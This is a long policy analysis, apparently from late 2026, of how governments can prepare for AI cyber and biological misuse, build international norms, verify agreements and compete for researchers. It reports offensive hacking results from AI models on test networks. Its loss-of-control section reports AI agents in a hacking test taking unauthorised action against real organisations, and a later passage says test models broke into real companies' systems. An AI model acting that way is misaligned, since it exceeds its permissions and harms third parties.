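Cyber security is the best test of this approach so far, because the capability, the warnings and the defensive work all came within one year. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across ten attempts. It got stuck on AISI's simulation of an industrial site, but had solved that too by late May.

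The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

AISI built harder networks in response. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing and building the network, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.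 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The missing safeguards matter when assessing the product OpenAI sells, but less for a future open-weight equivalent, whose users could remove them. The missing security team matters more, because the test does not show whether people or software watching for intruders would have caught the model in time. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that experts recommend, so the result still suggests that a well-designed network is no longer enough by itself.

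### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the buffer to defend against hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

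Repairs did not keep pace with discoveries. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before publishing them had barely begun, so the early patch count was bound to be low.

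When the security company VulnCheck checked again in November, it counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). That comparison probably makes the programme look worse than it is, because the total appears to include many findings that nobody had yet checked or reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives later figures from Anthropic, which cover 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Only 629 of those flaws, about one in eight, were confirmed as patched.

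Companies fix their own software much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In May it reported that users of its Claude Security tool, mostly companies working on their own code, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, so flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in VulnCheck's count. The project may therefore have done more good than the public figures show, but outsiders can't check. The security expert Schneier complained about this in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic replies that publishing the details before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk.

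Anthropic has since tried to speed up the open-source work. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, without a human checking them first. This removes one delay but leaves the maintainers to sort real flaws from false ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Finding flaws is now easier than checking and fixing them, so a government that wants to benefit from early access should probably fund people who can do both. Well-staffed projects can handle much of this work. The maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October.

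Early access also requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Safeguards against criminals hinder security teams too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. Governments could help developers vet applicants, especially small hospitals and water companies that the developers don't know. But a government without a frontier developer can't guarantee its own defenders' access, as America's allies learned when Anthropic shut off its models in June.

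### Open models and slow upgrades

For hacking, the buffer depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, which it described as a short window for defenders to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over a network like Zero Energy, in mid-November 2026. If the same lag holds, an open model with this ability should appear between March and June 2027, and perhaps sooner, since GPT-6.2's predecessor also had it.

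Many infrastructure operators can't replace their systems that quickly. Power stations and waterworks often keep control equipment for decades, and may have to wait for a planned shutdown to change it. They also have to test updates carefully, since a faulty one could stop the supply just as an attack could. An operator that began a two-year replacement when GPT-6.2 Astra came out would finish in November 2028, 17 to 20 months after the expected open equivalent. To meet the condition with a restriction alone, governments would have to keep such models off the internet for that whole time.

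Operators can take other steps within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. Bengio and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and keeping backups offline. A water company can take some of these steps long before it replaces its pumps' controllers. Offline backups help operators recover even if every other defence comes too late.

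The first attacks suggest these basic measures matter a great deal. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency partly blamed cheap, capable open models, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Organisations that had fixed known problems would have been much safer.

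British officials expect cyberattacks to get worse. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that AI can now find and exploit weaknesses on a huge scale, including ones that organisations have tolerated for too long. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of "tech on the cheap". If that forecast is right, operators could still finish some slow upgrades in time, but only if they start now.

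Sceptics reasonably reply, as Epoch AI reports, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions about Mythos, but weaker evidence about open models. GPT-5.5 was a closed model that OpenAI could monitor, and criminals need time to learn new tools. The NCSC's figures are also hard to interpret, because attackers who use AI may simply have replaced some who worked by hand.

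### Biology's longer lead times

Biological defences take longer to build than most software repairs. Once a programmer has written a patch, millions of computers can install it at almost no cost, but a factory has to make every dose of a vaccine and someone has to give it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after researchers published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Scientists have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of the measures Toner suggests.

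Governments have to prepare for a biological attack before they know which pathogen an attacker will use. They can stockpile masks and antibiotics, build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and develop drugs that work against many viruses. They can also pay for disease surveillance, in which laboratories look for unusual outbreaks so that doctors can respond sooner. All of these measures would also help against natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

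Screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to be quicker. The companies that make DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. This is an avoidance measure, and an attacker can get around it by finding one company that doesn't check. Governments must therefore get suppliers in many countries to follow the same rules, which may take years even though the screening software already exists.

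OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, a tool it launched in 2025, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer before this capability spreads had already begun. Later that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

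By December 2026 the best open models had far overtaken the closed models of early 2025 in general ability. The buffer for this capability may therefore be over, though general ability is an imperfect guide to skill in virology. Most vaccine programmes that governments started after the warning would be unfinished.

Restriction may delay the spread of specialised biological tools for longer than it delays the spread of general models. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could sometimes restore the missing ability. It also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, sharing a tool only with trusted scientists offers little protection once the laboratory has published its method.

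### Attackers' advantages

The same AI can help both attackers and defenders, and the offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of one over the other. If AI helps attackers more, damage may rise even when defenders get every new model first. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in hacking, at least for now, because they can use it more freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent fails or breaks something. A hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could lose access to patient records through a single mistake, so its staff will want to check each change.

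Anthropic is more optimistic about the long run. Developers who use AI to check programs before release should leave fewer flaws for attackers to find, so the greatest danger would come while AI is finding flaws in old software faster than people can fix them. Some projects aim to remove whole classes of flaws. The American defence research agency DARPA, for example, is funding tools that translate programs from the programming language C into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. If this argument is right, a buffer of limited length can be enough, because defenders need it only during the transition.

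There is less reason to expect AI to favour defenders in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can help criminals exploit them. Governments that fund defensive AI have to consider who else will use the results.

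The buffer can also disappear without warning. Toner mentions that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Millions of people might then have the capability on the day anyone learns of it. Advance warning and restrictions on new models would not help, and only defences already in place, or remedies, would reduce the damage.

Several threats may also arrive together. In the earlier example, an 11-month buffer was enough for 10 months of work. If a second danger requires another 10 months from the same people at the same time, the work takes 20 months and at least one of the defences will be late. Toner fears a period of a few years in which governments face several new kinds of misuse along with economic disruption and international crises, and is not optimistic about how society would cope. Measures that help against many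 dangers, such as offline backups and spare hospital capacity, are therefore worth more than they would be against any single threat.

### Loss of control

Toner does not offer adaptation buffers as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Societies have long experience of criminals using new tools, but none of machines more capable than people. A buffer also exists because the first developer has a capability before dangerous people do, whereas an uncontrollable system would be dangerous from the start, even while only its developer had it. AISI saw a small example of this in 2026, when AI agents in one of its own hacking tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

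Some defences would still help, because a network that keeps out criminals is also harder for a runaway AI agent to enter. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a gradual loss of control, in which people rely more and more on AI to make decisions. Bengio and colleagues suggest designing important services so that people can keep them running when an AI system fails. These measures suit systems that make mistakes or slowly displace human judgement. They would offer much less protection against a system that was better than its overseers at finding ways around the defences. Developers would have to prevent that danger before they built or ran such a system.

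## Setting international norms

A developer that spends months testing a dangerous system may fall behind one that doesn't. A government can require its own companies to test, but it has no authority over foreign ones. It can try to influence foreign companies by establishing a norm, which is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and people often confuse it with the documents that accompany it. A technical standard specifies how to do something, such as measure a model's skill in virology. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no court will enforce. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, though many treaties have no inspectors or penalties. Governments can adopt any of these without changing what anyone expects, and a norm can exist without them. For example, if most developers expected one another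 not to publish a model that helps novices make pathogens, and shunned any that published one, that would be a norm even if nobody had written it down.

### How norms work without enforcement

Some of the pressure comes from reputation. A company that releases dangerous models may lose customers, staff and investors, and other states may refuse to make deals with a government that broke an earlier one. Reputation restrains only those who need other people's goodwill, so it works better on a large company than on a criminal gang or a secret military laboratory.

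A norm can also coordinate parties that share an interest in being careful. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to test a new model for three months or release it at once. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. A laboratory that tests while the other rushes gets nothing. If a laboratory that rushes alone gets 2, each prefers to test as long as it expects the other to, so a credible norm is enough. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If a laboratory that rushes alone gets 4, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The norm will then fail unless the penalty for breaking it, such as lost reputation, is greater than 1. Much of the disagreement about AI norms is about which of these two situations the United States and China are in.

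Professions can refuse certain work even when their governments would allow it. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely kept to it until scientists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California the next year. AI workers have had less success. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

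The ties that spread AI knowledge between countries can also spread this kind of restraint, because researchers can learn what their foreign colleagues consider dangerous and try to persuade them. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyber attacks on its own. By late 2026 OpenAI's best models could take over a hardened test network unaided, and Moonshot had published a model that refused none of the British testers' hacking tasks. Developers had reached that red line and may have crossed it. Most of the scientists who agreed to it were academics who didn't decide what companies built. A research community can probably restrain AI only if the people who run or staff the leading laboratories share its view.

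### What the biological weapons ban shows

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a good test of whether a norm can matter when a great power breaks it. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody has the power to inspect them. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the ban has probably made these weapons much less important anyway. Only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have them, and a scientist could not admit to working on them. A government that wants such a programme therefore has to hide it, which makes it harder to recruit staff and buy equipment. It also can't openly threaten anyone with the weapons, so they lose much of their value as a deterrent.

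But nobody can be very certain which weapons states would have built or used without the convention, as Trager concedes in a footnote. Trager thinks they would have used them more, because some leaders have been willing to shock and intimidate rival countries and their own people. Open programmes also became rare for other reasons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germs are also hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops. Trager notes that some powerful countries considered biological and chemical weapons less effective than their other weapons, so they worried less about monitoring.

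The case therefore shows that a norm can survive a huge violation when the banned weapon isn't very useful. It can't show that the norm alone would have been enough, or that secret programmes are rare, since violators have strong reasons to hide them.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case because states expect them to be useful. They may eventually strike precisely without endangering their operators. Governments discussed them for eight years under a UN weapons convention, and in December 2021, by Trager's account, they barely agreed to ten more days of talks. Advanced AI in general is even more useful, so a norm against building it would lack the main condition that helped the biological ban, which was that states expected little use from the weapons. A norm against giving the public a model that can help make pathogens has a better chance, because few governments would gain anything from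 breaking it.

The Soviet programme also supports both sides of the argument about scientists. Thousands of them worked on the weapons despite the ban. But in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris and revealed how large the programme was. The convention had no inspectors to find the violation, but contact with foreigners exposed it.

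### Signatures on AI agreements

Governments have signed many statements about AI since 2023, but these have affected what governments know more than what developers do. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories, which included the United States and China, promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on development. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models at about the same time, and the summit commissioned the expert assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

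Companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later 20, agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, made the promise but was not among the 12. This is still a real change, because very few companies had such a policy before 2024, but the companies can change their limits because they set them themselves.

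At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told delegates he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration largely about spreading AI's benefits. The number of signatures grew from summit to summit as the statements became less concerned with catastrophe, so it is a poor measure of progress on safety.

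The United States issued the main statement on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. They agreed, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their lifetimes and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The United States already had its own rules for autonomous weapons, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the declaration changed its conduct. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in Spain signed its closing statement, and neither the United States nor China did.

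China and the United States did agree on one narrow point in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, though neither was known to be planning to give up that control. The statement may make it harder for a future leader to hand the decision to a machine, but outsiders cannot observe whether it has affected anyone's plans.

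The United Nations has concentrated on establishing the facts about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence. It also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still be useful if it helps governments agree on which dangers are real, because they are unlikely to share expectations about a danger that some of them deny.

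### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI. China gave no date, and the United States had issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade talks.

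Later that month the leaders met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments announced these results, but they used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

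Several American models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. If one broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. The developer would have to notice the break-in and tell Washington, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a call. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

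*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue and expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But it also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

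The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise not to launch a major military operation without human involvement. Only the narrower version would allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets after a general orders an attack.

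The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. So far the understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published.

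Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. AsiaOne notes that earlier that week the US Commerce Department had taken steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

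### A shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists

Unofficial talks have produced more detailed proposals. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning the participants are experts who don't speak for their governments. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations discuss how to keep AI from helping criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries.

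Kyle Chan, one of the Americans, proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that a criminal can't switch to whichever country's models are less strict. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up hotlines. A terrorist group might attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other, and a hotline would let the governments work out who was responsible before either retaliated.

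Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, broadly agrees but argues that rules focused narrowly on containment could hinder legitimate innovation, widen technology gaps between countries and make it harder for poorer ones to catch up. Qi would rather strengthen safeguards and regulators than impose "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and would start small, for example with each country adopting its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. China and the United States could take such steps without trusting each other much. Qi's approach also gives China a reason to accept safety measures while opposing American chip controls.

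Some of Chan's proposals would be harder to carry out. Common guidelines do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Sharing information about attackers is risky when governments may be among them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Telling Beijing how American agencies detect such misuse might help the next group avoid detection. Michael O'Hanlon, another American participant, thinks these measures will probably work only if the major powers share a purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other.

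### The case that Beijing would cheat

Some analysts oppose any agreement with China to limit AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind in AI models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They say Beijing knows that American courts will make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They also expect Beijing to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, to write the rules in its own favour.

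They also point to Atoms for Peace, the American programme launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. An AI agreement that offered technology in return for good behaviour could fail in the same way.

The second reason depends largely on the first. If both countries kept to an agreement and slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead. China might still use a long pause to build up its chip industry, but a country that is behind gains much more by cheating than by complying. The main question is therefore how much the United States would lose if China cheated. Let c be the probability that the rival cheats without being caught, G the gain if both sides comply, and L the loss if only the rival cheats. An agreement is worthwhile if

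(1 − c) × G > c × L

which is the same as c < G / (G + L). If G is 10 and L is 2, the agreement is worth signing unless the chance of undetected cheating is above 83%. If L is 90, that chance must be below 10%.

An incident channel is like the first case, since a government that keeps its promise to report accidents loses little if its rival stays silent. The biological weapons ban was similar for the United States because it still had nuclear weapons. A halt to frontier development is closer to the second case, because a secret programme might gain a decisive lead. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore a strong objection to an unverified halt but a weak one to the modest measures the two governments have discussed.

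Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section of their article that contains this argument.) This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but some other promises are easier to check.

### Counting chips and counting ideas

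| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Not to publish models above a certain level of ability | Nearly everything, because anyone can download and test a published model, but only after the release |
| To limit the largest training runs | The size and power use of data centres, and what the chips are doing if inspectors have access |
| To report serious incidents | Only incidents that someone else discovers |
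| Not to do certain research | Very little, unless insiders talk |
| To keep a human in military decisions | Almost nothing, because an army can change its software after the inspectors leave |

Chips are easier to count than ideas because they are physical and frontier training needs many of them. A cluster of 100,000 leading chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs large buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Scher notes that arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards let each side monitor the other this way and forbade interference. But researchers can develop many new algorithms on a handful of chips, which draw about as much power as an electric shower and which satellites could not detect.

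Verifying a ban on research would therefore depend mostly on people. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The American financial regulator already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Companies could have an AI system read their code and report only whether it contained banned research, so that foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

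These methods would work better in open societies. An American engineer who reports a violation can speak to a journalist or hire a lawyer, while a Chinese engineer might have to flee the country first. This supports the sceptics' complaint that an agreement would bind the two sides unequally. Precedents for forcing access aren't encouraging either. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but Scher points out that none has ever done so.

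Automation could make research even harder to monitor. If AI systems do most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher adds that automated researchers are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human ones, especially if small models can do the work on consumer hardware. But inspectors could monitor automated researchers far more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. A government that wants verifiable limits on research has reason to negotiate them while the work still depends on a fairly small number of people.

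## Attracting, training and keeping researchers

Governments compete to employ the same people who could make limits on AI research verifiable. Researchers who move abroad help AI spread because they take with them know-how that papers leave out. A country can also gain researchers by being open, whereas export controls work by blocking one of the ways AI spreads.

A government can attract researchers from abroad, train its own, keep the ones it has, or restrict where researchers go and whom they work with. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. India trains many engineers, but ThePrint reports that India had the largest net outflow of AI talent of any country in Stanford's 2025 data, more than double Canada's. A rule that keeps out a few suspect applicants may also lead many good ones to apply elsewhere.

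### Where leading researchers trained and now work

Most studies of AI talent sample researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference and use the country of their first degree as a proxy for where they come from. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field because the conference rejects about three quarters of submissions. The newest version is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, published in September 2026. It covers 10,280 researchers, about 40% of the authors at the 2025 conference, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

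The table adds 2019 figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The 2022 figures are the ones Ma and Yang use for comparison.

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
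| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

China now employs more of these researchers than the United States does. But the conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors also doubled, the number working in the United States rose by nearly half, even though their share fell by a quarter. China is adding top researchers faster. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Europe lost ground, and that ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top workplaces.

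The conference samples probably overstate China's strength in AI talent. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories that publish little. It found that 15% of 483 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, while about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the OpenAI list includes marketing and design staff, but they illustrate that conference authors and the builders of frontier models are different groups.

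Data on migration are more mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. More were still arriving than leaving, according to Fortune (2026). China attracts few foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. That ratio leaves out the growing share of Chinese researchers who go home. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019.

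Most Chinese researchers who settle in America stay. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. CSET, Georgetown's technology policy centre, had similarly found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. But all 100 researchers were already established in America by 2019, so the result doesn't cover students who have since decided not to come. America seems to be weaker at attracting researchers than at keeping them.

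An average can also hide one important departure. Yang Zhilin was among the ten who went to China. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### DeepSeek's authors

The careers of DeepSeek's researchers are a more direct test of whether China still needs American training. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used a public index of research to trace the careers of the 223 people named on the company's first five main papers. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 people named on seven papers. Of the 271 whose career records they found, 145 (53.5%) had never held a position outside Chinese institutions.

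The update also reports that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a failure of American retention. The sample can't show that, because people who trained in the United States and stayed there would rarely appear on a Chinese company's papers. The update's finding that a longer stay in America made no difference to who returned is based on just 13 people.

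The study is evidence that China can train frontier researchers by itself, though foreign experience is still relevant. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have had purely Chinese careers, a smaller proportion than in the whole group. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were also the most cited. They may have been exceptional before they went to America, so their citations don't prove that American training made the difference.

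### Exile, visas and prosecutions

Talented people tend to go where research is already thriving, so counting researchers does not show how much a country gains by admitting them. Economists have therefore looked for events that moved people for reasons unrelated to how strong research was where they went.

After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and many moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields. Because chemists with promising specialities might have found it easier to enter the United States, Moser and her colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields of all the dismissed chemists, including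 those who never reached America, and again found a substantial rise. The gain came mostly from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, rather than from established American inventors becoming more productive.

The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI, but its size may differ. The patents accumulated over decades, whereas AI companies measure their leads in months. A country's AI developers can also read a foreign researcher's papers without hiring the researcher, which should make an arrival less valuable than in the 1930s. That difference shrinks as leading companies publish less.

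In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), Britta Glennon found that multinational companies denied visas for skilled workers in the United States hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon tested this in two ways, using the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The first test used the 2004 fall in the annual cap from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt some companies much more than others. The second used two later years in which so many companies applied at once that the government held lotteries to decide which of them got their workers. Companies added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each rejected visa, and the most international companies added about 0.9.

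This result applies fairly well to large AI companies, which already have laboratories abroad. If a company like this loses 1,000 visas, it might create 400 to 900 jobs in other countries. The company keeps those workers' output, but the United States loses the training they would have given colleagues and the start-ups they might have founded, and another country gains an AI workforce. A visa limit intended to protect American technology can therefore help spread it. The result applies less well to a university or small start-up, which has no foreign office and so loses the worker.

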